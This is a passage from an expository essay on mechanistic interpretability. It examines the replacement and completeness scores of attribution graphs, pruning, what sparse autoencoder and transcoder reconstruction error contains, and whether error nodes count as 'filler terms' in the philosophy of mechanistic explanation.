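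Researchers also tested whether influence predicts what happens in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of switching off the earlier one was 0.72. They switched off only features, so the results don't show whether an error node's influence is equally accurate.

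### The replacement score and the completeness score

Ameisen and colleagues summarise the role of error nodes in a graph with two numbers. The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens on the output:

$$R = \sum_{\text{tokens } k} B_{\text{output},\,k}.$$

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so no path that starts at a token can pass through one. The score therefore measures the share of influence that reaches the output from the tokens without passing through error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of paths from tokens to outputs that run entirely through features.

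The completeness score, in the same paper's definition, is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over the nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. Writing $I_t$ for the influence of node $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ for the share of its input that comes from error nodes,

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t},$$

where the sums cover the nodes that have inputs.

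Both scores are easier to understand as the results of a random walk that starts at the output. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the shares in $A$. It ends at a node without inputs, which must be a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token. The completeness score is the share of steps, over many walks, that do not land on an error node.

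In the small graph, 30 of 100 such walks would go to $e_2$ on the first step and 70 to F2. Of these 70, 28 would go on to $e_1$ and 42 to F1. The 42 at F1 would then reach the token, so the replacement score is 0.42. The walks take 100 + 70 + 42 = 212 steps, of which 58 land on an error node, so the completeness score is 154/212, or about 0.73.

The second figure depends on whether the token and the error nodes are counted. They have no inputs to average, so the calculation above leaves them out. Counting them as nodes that get none of their input from errors would raise the score to about 0.81, which means error nodes would improve a score meant to penalise them. Comparing completeness scores from different software requires checking which convention each program uses.

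The random walk also shows how the two scores are related. Each walk lands on an error node at most once, because it ends there. If $L$ is the average number of steps in a walk, then

$$C = 1 - \frac{1-R}{L}.$$

For a given replacement score, longer paths therefore raise completeness. Suppose a third feature, F3, only passes on what F2 does, so that the output gets 0.7 of its input from F3, and F3 gets all of its input from F2. The replacement score is still 0.42, but the completeness score rises from 0.73 to 0.79, even though F3 explains nothing about where F2's input came from. Graphs from per-layer transcoders contain many such repeated features, like the seven Copenhagen steps that the cross-layer transcoder collapsed.

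The published scores show the effect of path length. Ameisen and colleagues list scores for two graphs of the same prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone". Both transcoders have 10 million features.

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost equal completeness scores, and their features get about equal shares of their input from error, but their replacement scores are far apart. Most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage on this prompt seems to come from its shorter paths, which have fewer steps at which error can enter. If every node got the same share of its input from error nodes, the completeness score would be the remaining share, and the replacement score would be that share raised to the power of the number of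 steps from the output back to a token. With average paths of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer one, this gives replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40. The path lengths come from graphs for a different prompt, so the agreement with the actual scores is only rough.

These scores are for one example. Ameisen and colleagues also compared average scores over 260 short passages. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders again brought the largest improvement, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

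The scores may also depend on the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* computed both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using autoencoder features, some of which summarise an entire turn. Features trained to summarise turns scored better than per-token features that the researchers combined afterwards. The paper suggests that tokens may account for a smaller share of all influence in longer contexts, but leaves this for future work. If they do, a low replacement score on a long prompt does not necessarily mean that the features are worse.

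If a transcoder has no features, every walk has a single step, from the output to a token or an error node. Both scores then equal the share of the output's input that comes directly from tokens, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. This share can be greater than zero, but the scores still depend on the error, whereas the exact match does not. A transcoder that copies the MLP's own neurons has no error and gets 1 on both scores, although it makes nothing easier to read. High scores therefore mean that error has little influence, but the features may still be hard to understand. Ameisen and colleagues evaluate interpretability separately.

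### Pruning

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers remove most of it before reading it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total. Then they rank the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way and keep those that account for 98%. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. The thresholds typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

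To score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as error. The effect is large on one of their acronym prompts, which the model completes by abbreviating a made-up "International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Pruning removes the least influential nodes first, so the completeness score falls faster as the graph shrinks. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by 0.04, whereas cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, which is about ten times as much per node removed.

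If we remove F1, a feature that researchers already understand, from the small graph, the 0.6 of F2's input that came from F1 counts as error and every walk ends at an error node. The replacement score falls from 0.42 to 0 and the completeness score from 0.73 to 0.41. The scores would be the same if F1 had been an error node all along, so they can't be used to tell a part that someone left out from a part that nobody understands.

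Limits on computation have a similar effect. Tracing back from every active feature in a long prompt would take too much memory, so the software explores the most influential ones first. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, traced back from at most 7,500 features per graph. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues describe, the software counts features it has not yet explored as errors when it estimates which nodes matter most.

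The diagrams in published explanations are even smaller, because researchers pick a few groups of features from the pruned graph by hand. Ameisen and colleagues choose not to score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that indicate that the text is a math problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does score its simplified graphs, in which software groups features by concept. Its scores count only influence that flows through the grouped features, so any feature outside a group lowers the score, even if it has a clear label. These scores therefore measure something different from the telephone graph's 0.80 and 0.61.

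## What the reconstruction error contains

The replacement and completeness scores measure how much influence passes through error nodes, but not what the error vectors contain. If an error node holds features that a larger transcoder would have learned, more training could recover them, but if it holds only the transcoder's own mistakes, there may be nothing in the model to find. Researchers have studied the contents of errors almost entirely with sparse autoencoders, whose error is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, so the results apply to attribution graphs mainly by analogy.

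### Three possible sources

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a simple model of an activation $x$, as a sum of features plus a remainder:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x).$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one token. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ is whatever a small number of directions can't express. It might be noise, or information that the network represents nonlinearly. An autoencoder with a dictionary of $m$ features learns, at best, the $m$ most common ones, with slightly wrong strengths $\hat w_i$ and directions $\hat y_i$. Its error therefore has three parts:

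$$x-\hat x = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\,y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense structure}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\big(w_i\,y_i-\hat w_i\,\hat y_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

(The paper prints the last term with its sign reversed, which makes no difference to the experiments.)

A larger dictionary should miss fewer features. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which the frequency of a chemical element or a city in text predicted whether an autoencoder learned a feature for it. A small dictionary might have a feature for oxygen but not hafnium, while a larger one might have both. Dense structure should remain in the error however many features one adds, as long as only a few can be active at once. Introduced error, such as the shrinkage that a sparsity penalty causes, depends on how the autoencoder encodes and decodes, so a better autoencoder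 could remove it without learning anything new about the model.

Linear regression can help separate the error caused by features the autoencoder hasn't learned from the error the autoencoder introduces. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular features and the autoencoder has learned only one. The error is then the part of the activation that points along the other feature, which is a linear function of the activation. If the missing feature is either off or on at a fixed strength $s$, the squared length of the error is $s$ times the feature's strength, so it is also a linear function of the activation. Introduced error comes from a nonlinear network, and Engels and colleagues assume that no linear function of the activation predicts it.

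| Source of the error | Effect of a larger dictionary | Linear prediction from the activation | Autoencoder trained on this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | It shrinks | Good | Finds readable features |
| Dense structure | Little change | Good only if it has directions of its own | Reconstructs it poorly |
| Introduced error | Little change | Poor | Finds few readable features |

### What a linear map predicts

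Engels and colleagues tested these predictions on 329 publicly available autoencoders for the residual streams of three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 or so tokens of each, because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions on 150,000 and tested them on the rest.

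The abstract says that a linear map of the activation predicts "about half" of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. In the detailed results, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and between 70% and 95% of the variance of its squared norm. Shi and colleagues add that the figure for the vector is an average over its coordinates, which weights them all equally however much each one varies. It is therefore not exactly a share of the total error.

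Shrinkage can't account for the result. The reconstructions from one of the autoencoder suites were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the regression had only learned to lengthen them, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

The predictable share of the error vector was smaller for autoencoders with larger dictionaries or more active features, as we would expect if missing features made up much of that share. The regression alone can't rule out dense structure, though, because a linear map would also capture a dense component that occupied its own directions.

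The length of the error depended more on context than on the word. In most layers, the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active features and the model's own loss all predicted the error's length much less well than the full activation. The token's identity did better only in the first few layers. Larger autoencoders also had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small autoencoder's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger one's error well. If missing features were the only source of error, we might expect a larger dictionary to correct the error on some tokens and leave it unchanged on others. A roughly uniform reduction suggests that much of the error on each token has a source that adding features does not remove.

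### What a larger dictionary leaves behind

Engels and colleagues subtracted the linear prediction from the error and called the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, with the number of active features held fixed, this remainder stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the dictionary grew, while the linearly predictable part shrank. The same pattern appeared for individual tokens. At some other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat, but those layers had too few autoencoders to measure the trend well.

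They propose that the nonlinear part consists mostly of introduced error. To test whether their method could detect such error, they needed activations with known features, so they passed an autoencoder's reconstructions through the autoencoder again as if they were activations. They added noise to the input to simulate dense structure and to the output to simulate introduced error. The method's estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and its estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on some property of real features that random directions lack. Shi and colleagues also point out that if a linear map can predict some of the introduced error, the method will count that part as dense structure.

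Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the linear part left 54%. Features from the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, by an automated test in which a language model uses a description of a feature to predict where it is active. Both differences support the proposal, but they are small. The linear part was also hard to learn, which is surprising if it consists mainly of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture.

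Engels and colleagues kept each autoencoder's decoder but replaced its encoder with a search for the best activations, allowing the same number of active features. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed. If the autoencoder introduces the nonlinear part, that error must come mostly from the directions the decoder learned. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a similar limit on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Recomputing the activations with a frozen decoder generally improved reconstruction when the learned directions were accurate, but the gains became much smaller as the directions got worse.

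Some of the error also has causes that researchers could trace. Features from the attention and MLP sublayers just before layer 20, and from the residual stream they add to, predicted 4% to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error at that layer. Attribution graphs omit any such dependence because their error nodes have no incoming edges.

The clearest evidence for missing features comes from training autoencoders on a narrower range of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The specialised autoencoders left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it. This suggests that the general-purpose autoencoders could have represented some of the missing clinical features but used their capacity for other kinds of text. Specialisation let the autoencoders learn more of these features,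 but it did not remove the nonlinear part of the error, which made up a larger share of what was left.

### How much the error disturbs the model

A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small suggested that the content of the reconstruction error matters, not just its size. The experiment replaced an activation in the residual stream with either the autoencoder's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. It measured the effect on the model's next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. For autoencoders of attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

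Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in later experiments with a different baseline, which weakens it as evidence that autoencoders introduce an unusually damaging kind of error. In these experiments, they moved the activation along the difference between two activations that the model had produced, rather than in a random direction. A plausible reason for the change is that most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have little to do with anything the model computes, so a random change has little effect. The difference between two real activations usually involves features that later layers use. On this reading, reconstruction errors are about as disruptive as ordinary differences of the same size between activations. That fits missing features well, but a poorly learned direction for a feature that the model uses could have the same effect.

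Engels and colleagues replaced an activation with its reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance each part restored. Both parts restored performance roughly in proportion to their size, the linear part perhaps slightly more, so the model's output depends on the nonlinear part as well.

### Ablating error nodes

Samuel Marks and colleagues studied error nodes in circuits for particular tasks in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). One task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to choose between forms such as "goes" and "go". Their circuits contain features and error nodes from autoencoders of the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. To measure how much of the model's performance a circuit accounts for, they ablated everything outside it, which here means replacing each node's value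 with its average over the dataset. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the performance measure, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. $m(M)$ is its value for the whole model, $m(C)$ its value when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value with every node ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit.

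Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance. When Marks and colleagues also removed the residual-stream error nodes, performance dropped severely, and adding more features could not make up the loss. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different method of selecting nodes. Performance also depended on features, since Marks and colleagues could eliminate it by ablating only a few of them, even with all the error nodes left in.

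A residual-stream autoencoder reconstructs the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, so removing its error alters the contributions of all those layers at that position. Removing an MLP's error alters only what one layer adds. The error nodes in a transcoder attribution graph are of this milder kind, so the severe result for the residual stream doesn't directly apply to them. Their effects can still accumulate over layers, because every MLP's error goes into the same stream.

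A closer study of the agreement task tested Gemma 2 2B on prompts with a relative clause, such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must be plural. The researchers, who call their results preliminary, first found a problem with the faithfulness formula. On many prompts the model barely preferred the correct verb, so the denominator was close to zero and the score could take almost any value. For example, if $m(M)$ is 0.4 and $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.3, a circuit with $m(C)=0.6$ gets a faithfulness of 3.

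They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model favoured the correct form by more than 4 logits. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. Even this average was misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

When the researchers ablated the residual-stream errors at the last token in every layer except the final two, faithfulness on the filtered prompts dropped to 0.13. With the errors still ablated, restoring about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the errors' contribution therefore seems to pass through those features, which the model fails to compute without the earlier errors.

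The researchers suggested that the errors contain intermediate steps. Several layers may each write part of a representation of "plural subject" into the residual stream, and an autoencoder may detect the feature only when all the parts are present. Until then, the parts would end up in the error. They would be unusual missing features, because they would correspond to a stage of the computation rather than a property of the text. But the restoration was incomplete, and the errors might instead contain ordinary features that the autoencoders had missed. The researchers doubted this, because a dozen autoencoders in a row would have had to miss information needed for something as common as verb agreement.

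Commenters on the study offered a less interesting explanation. A reconstruction without its error may be unlike anything the later layers encountered in training, so those layers may malfunction. On this view, adding the error back only makes the activation look normal again, and the error need not hold any information about the verb. The researchers replied that errors taken from a prompt with the opposite grammatical number increased the logit of the other verb form. A generic correction would not do this, so at least part of the error must be specific to the prompt. The commenters accepted that this weakened their explanation but thought both effects could be present. They proposed testing this by repeating the restoration with only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error. If only the nonlinear part mattered, their explanation would gain support.

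In a further experiment, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) changed features at one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model. It then set the next layer's features to exactly the values they should take after the change, but kept that layer's old error. The resulting logit difference between verb forms was still wrong by 0.269 on average, which suggests that the error also changes when earlier features change. Holding the errors fixed may therefore explain part of the gap between a local replacement model's predictions and the original model's behaviour after an intervention.

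### Whether scale removes the error

Researchers had noticed by 2024 that making autoencoders larger brought diminishing returns. Leo Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), fitted a formula to autoencoders for GPT-4 with $n$ features in the dictionary and $k$ of them active on each token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha+\beta_k\log k+\beta_n\log n+\gamma\log k\,\log n} + e^{\zeta+\eta\log k}.$$

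The first term falls as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain $n$, so it is the error that would remain with an infinitely large dictionary. With the fitted values and 50 active features, the first term is about $1.68\,n^{-0.18}$ and the second is about 0.19. Doubling the dictionary cuts the first term by only about 12%. At 16 million features, the first term is still about 0.08 and the total error is about 0.27, so the second term makes up more than two thirds of the error. Allowing more active features lowers the second term slightly. Larger language models also need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

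Gao and colleagues suspected that part of an activation has no sparse structure to find, much like noise. Shi and colleagues describe a control that supports this. On random Gaussian data, error fell with dictionary size far more slowly than on the activations of GPT-2 small, with exponents of about −0.04 and −0.26. If an activation contained a noise-like part, a larger dictionary would hardly reduce it. Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in which the share of unexplained variance for a dictionary of $n$ features is

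$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

This gives about 0.31 for 16,000 features and 0.22 for a million. The constant was larger than the nonlinear error they had measured, so they concluded that some linearly predictable error would remain at any dictionary size. Of the three sources, dense structure would account for this remaining error. But the constant is extrapolated beyond the size of any dictionary yet trained, and other curves might fit the same points with a lower constant.

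*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent account of what sparse features can't express. The researchers fitted scaling curves to 844 autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and measured the shape of the set of activations at each layer. Two properties of that shape matter most: its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point while staying in the set, and its curvature, how quickly it bends away from a flat surface. A few active features can only reconstruct points in a flat subspace, so on a curved set the reconstruction error should grow with the curvature and with the square of the distance that the flat piece has to cover.

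Curvature predicted how much each layer benefited from larger dictionaries. In the 9B model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation across layers, and for 87% when predicting layers left out of the fit. Because curvature and intrinsic dimension are correlated in real models, Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial sets where they could vary the two separately. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature better predicted the error left at the largest size. The autoencoders reconstructed perfectly flat sets almost without error.

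Shi and colleagues observe that a curved set need not impose a permanent floor on reconstruction error. More features can cover a curve in shorter flat pieces, much as a polygon with more sides comes closer to a circle. Zaher and colleagues claim only that the error falls slowly over the dictionary sizes they could test, and leave open whether it would vanish in an infinitely large dictionary. They could estimate a floor at only six layers, and it was higher at those with greater curvature and intrinsic dimension. The public autoencoders also differed in how long they had trained, so some of the apparent effect of dictionary size may come from training time.

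These fits all concern autoencoders, and much less is known about transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues got diminishing gains from larger transcoders, but this doesn't show whether the error levels off above zero. Testing that would require fitting a curve with a constant term to the errors of transcoders of many sizes, all with the same number of active features.

Some of the reasoning about autoencoders also applies to transcoders. A transcoder can lack features or learn inaccurate ones, and its decoder is linear, so it would have the same difficulty with a curved set of MLP outputs. But a transcoder can reproduce a ReLU MLP exactly by copying its neurons, so any floor on the error for such a layer would exist only at a given level of sparsity. The same is true of autoencoders, since Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the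 dimension of the activation.

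## Whether an error node is a filler term

No published work appears to call error nodes filler terms. The case for doing so is reconstructed from Craver's account of filler terms and the way Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs. But philosophers have asked whether neural networks have mechanisms and what a mechanistic explanation of one must include, and their answers provide some of the standards for judging this case.

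### Neural networks as mechanisms

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) argues that the search for mechanisms should guide explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. Rabiza adopts the requirement, from Craver's 2007 book, that an explanation include every causally relevant part and operation, "without gaps or placeholders". An error node looks like such a placeholder, but Rabiza discusses a different gap. A neural network is a mathematical specification that usually runs as matrix operations on ordinary chips, and a description of its layers omits what the chips do. He therefore calls functional descriptions of networks mechanism sketches, in which researchers deliberately omit structural details.

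By the definition that Machamer and colleagues gave in 2000, a description of an algorithm that omits the hardware is closer to a schema, since engineers can say how a chip multiplies matrices. Nobody can supply the contents of an error node. Rabiza defends omitting the physical details because people who evaluate or improve an algorithm seldom need them. This defence doesn't apply to reconstruction error, which is a gap in the account of the algorithm itself.

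One of Rabiza's examples shows how to close a gap of this kind. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI traced how simpler detectors feed into the curve-detecting neurons of an image classifier called InceptionV1, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their description. The handmade curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. Rabiza calls this step recomposition. Nobody can do the same for an error node, because its stored vector fits only one prompt and there is no readable rule for producing the vector for another prompt.

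*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions. The explanations must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real entities, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. The third condition requires a continuous causal chain "without any unexplained gaps". An attribution graph meets this condition along paths that run through tokens and features, if the features are accurate, but fails it along any path that starts at an error node.

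Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a measure of how well an explanation fits a model, called explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's own. If error nodes count as part of the explanation, a local replacement model satisfies this formula perfectly on its prompt, however poor its transcoder, so the formula can't detect the gap that the error nodes fill. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do say that the steps of the explanation should match the model's internal mechanisms, and a stored correction has no steps to compare.

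### The argument in four steps

The reconstructed argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A filler term marks a place in a described mechanism where something contributes to the phenomenon and its working is left undescribed.
2. An error node has a place, given by its layer and token position, and a measured effect on features and outputs.
3. An attribution graph contains no account of what produces an error node or what it represents.
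4. An error node is therefore a filler term.

The first premise condenses the three-question test for filler terms. The conclusion follows only if this premise is a definition, so that anything marking the kind of place it describes counts as a filler term. The second premise refers to the edges that leave error nodes in an attribution graph.

### Jobs, labels and disclosure

Most of Craver's examples of filler terms are verbs that name a function. "Encode," for example, means turning an experience into something the brain can store, but doesn't specify how the brain does this. "Error" indicates only that the transcoder's output differed from the layer's, without naming any function the layer performed.

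A defender of the argument could say that an error node's outgoing edges give it a role. If the node strongly excites a feature for plural subjects, its role is to excite that feature, and a researcher could label the arrow this way. But the label only restates the measured effect, which may not hold on the next prompt. A verb like "encode" at least limits what could fill the gap to things that store information.

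The objection is partly right. Among the gap markers that Craver lists, an error node is more like a question mark than like the word "encode". The first premise covers error nodes only if "filler term" includes every kind of gap marker. On that reading, the conclusion is only that an error node marks a gap, which is weaker than it seems.

Another objection to calling error nodes filler terms is that an error node explicitly marks a gap in the explanation and attaches a number to it, whereas the word "encode" can obscure a gap for years. This objection is weaker. Openness makes a filler term less dangerous, but Craver also counts openly acknowledged placeholders as filler terms, and "channel" was one in the 1960s.

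Error nodes openly mark what an explanation leaves out, but simplified diagrams can omit them. Ameisen and colleagues explain the "DAG" acronym with a diagram that shows only tokens, groups of similar features and the output. A reader who sees only that diagram may take the chain of features to be the complete explanation.

The number attached to an error node is less unusual than it looks. The equation that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the total current across a nerve cell's membrane is

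$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4(V-V_K) + G_{Na}m^3h(V-V_{Na}) + G_l(V-V_l).$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the next two are the potassium and sodium currents. The last is the "leakage current", which lumps together smaller currents of other ions. Like an error node, it has a definite place and a measurable size, but its components are unnamed. It also has a formula that relates it to the voltage $V$, so a physiologist can calculate the leak at untested voltages, whereas an error node is a constant. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that Hodgkin and Huxley could have used lookup tables for the conductances, since they only wanted the right outputs. An error node resembles a lookup table with a single entry, for the prompt that the researchers ran.

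### What occupies the place

The second premise assumes that something in the network has the error node's place and effect. But an error node depends on a reconstruction that the original model never computes. Ion channels stayed the same when physiologists revised their models of them, but the error changes, perhaps even in sign, if researchers retrain the transcoder with a different size or penalty. The layer's output stays the same.

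Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition for researchers to find. Autoencoders divide a model's activations into more or fewer features depending on the experimenters' choices, which many researchers treat as a defect. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where one scientist studies whole organs and another the molecules in a cell, and neither level is the only real one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, if dependence on a dictionary disqualified error nodes, it would disqualify features as well.

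The size of the gap in an explanation depends on how the mechanism is described. For example, adding transfer RNA to a sketch of protein synthesis makes its gap smaller. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder is already committed to the theory that features are sparse and correspond to directions. The error is whatever a dictionary of a given size fails to capture under that theory.

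The reply removes only part of the difficulty. Zamecnik's 1953 diagram lacked a step that ordered the amino acids, but cells did have some way of ordering them. For a particular error node, researchers still have to show that the layer does something the features leave out. Error nodes also do poorly on Craver's marks of a real part, which include a stable set of properties and agreement between independent methods, because the error vector differs from prompt to prompt and from dictionary to dictionary. The best evidence of stability comes from Engels and colleagues, who found that large and small autoencoders have large errors on the same tokens. That finding concerns only the length of the error, and its contents could still vary.

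The measured effect of an error doesn't settle whether it is a filler term either, although it would make the error count as a cause by the test that Millière and Buckner adopt. A researcher can intervene on an error by subtracting its vector from the layer's output, and the model will usually respond. But suppose that a layer contributes 5 to some logit and someone describes this as 100 plus a "counterweight" of −95. Subtracting the counterweight raises the logit by 95, even though nothing in the layer corresponds to it. The experiment shows only that the logit depends on the layer's output, which was already known.

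The same problem applies to features, but there is more evidence about them. A feature recurs across many texts, so researchers can check whether it appears where its label predicts and whether changing it has similar effects each time. They can't check an error node this way because it belongs to one prompt.

### Missing causes and unknown contents

Machamer and colleagues require productive continuity, meaning that each stage of a mechanism gives rise to the next. The filler term "encode" links an experience to a later memory. An error node has edges on only one side, so it could seem too poorly connected to mark a gap between stages, as a filler term does.

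An error node has no inputs in the transcoder graph because of the method, since the error does depend on earlier layers in the original model. The graph therefore lacks the continuity that mechanists ask for, even though the model has it. This leaves a larger gap than an ordinary filler term does, because the causes are missing as well as the workings.

A more basic objection to the third premise is that nothing about the error is unknown, since anyone with the weights of the model and the transcoder can compute it exactly on any prompt. Researchers can also look inside an MLP as often as they like, whereas biologists in 1965 couldn't look inside a channel. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how strange it is that the field has perfectly repeatable experiments and exact measurements, yet researchers still don't understand what they measure.

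But a formula for the error describes it at a level where nobody finds an explanation. Millière and Buckner call treating such a description as an explanation the "Re-description Fallacy". Their related chapter in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Buckner and Millière, 2024) places experiments on networks within the framework of causal abstraction, which aims to align low-level computations with interpretable high-level models. In this framework, the weights give the low-level account of an error, but the high-level account is missing. The third premise still holds if it concerns the level at which the graph describes everything else.

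Another part of the premise is that the graph lacks an account of what the error represents. Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries information, from its content, the thing it is about. For a feature, researchers have a candidate for each, such as a direction for the vehicle and the label "plural subject" for the content. For an error node, they have at most a vehicle, which may be several vehicles added together.

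Experiments can reveal something about an error's content. Millière and Buckner, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, use the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for representation. A state must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Millière and Buckner illustrate the need for the second criterion with an analogy. Someone could throw block letters into a pond and perhaps decode the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word. The swapped errors that raised the logit of the other verb form in the Gemma 2 2B agreement study seem to meet all three criteria for grammatical number. They came from residual-stream autoencoders, but they show that an error's contents need not stay unknown. The third premise is therefore true of the graph as drawn, but could become false for a particular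 error after further work, as it did for "channel".

### When the error corrects the explanation

An error node can also be large because the features contain a mistake. Suppose that an MLP layer raises the logit of "goes" by 5. Some features correctly account for 4 of this. The remaining 1 comes from something the layer does for which the transcoder has no feature. In addition, one feature that should have stayed off is active and adds 3. The features then add up to 7, and the error is

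$$5 - 7 = -2 = \underbrace{+1}_{\text{missing}}\;\underbrace{-\,3}_{\text{correction}}.$$

Nothing in the layer lowers the logit by 2, so a researcher who reads the error node as a filler term would look for a component that does not exist. The layer's unexplained part raises the logit. The −3 corrects the sketch by cancelling a contribution that the layer never made, and does not represent a hidden component of the model.

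Improving the transcoder has odd effects on the error node, as the following variants show. The last column gives the error's share of the total input in absolute value, as in an attribution graph, assuming the logit has no other inputs.

| Transcoder | Sum of features | Error | Error's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 + 3 = 7 | −2 | 2/9 = 22% |
| Missing feature added | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | −3 | 3/11 = 27% |
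| False activation removed | 4 | +1 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Both changes | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 | 0% |

Adding the missing feature corrects an omission but raises the error's share, because the error no longer contains a +1 that partly offsets the correction for the false activation. Removing the false activation instead turns the error node from negative to positive. If the false feature had added 1 instead of 3, the original features would have summed to 5 and the error would have been zero, even though one feature was missing and another was false.

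A correction can do more harm when researchers intervene. Suppose some earlier feature activates the false one but has no effect on the real layer's output. If a researcher suppresses the earlier feature, the original model's layer still contributes 5. In the local replacement model, the false feature disappears but the stored −2, which was correct only while that feature was active, remains, so the layer contributes 4 − 2 = 2.

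This is the strongest objection to the argument, because an error node could have a place, an effect and no description and still not stand for anything in the mechanism. The objection is plausible, since Engels and colleagues found evidence that autoencoders introduce a substantial part of their own error, although nobody has measured that share for transcoders.

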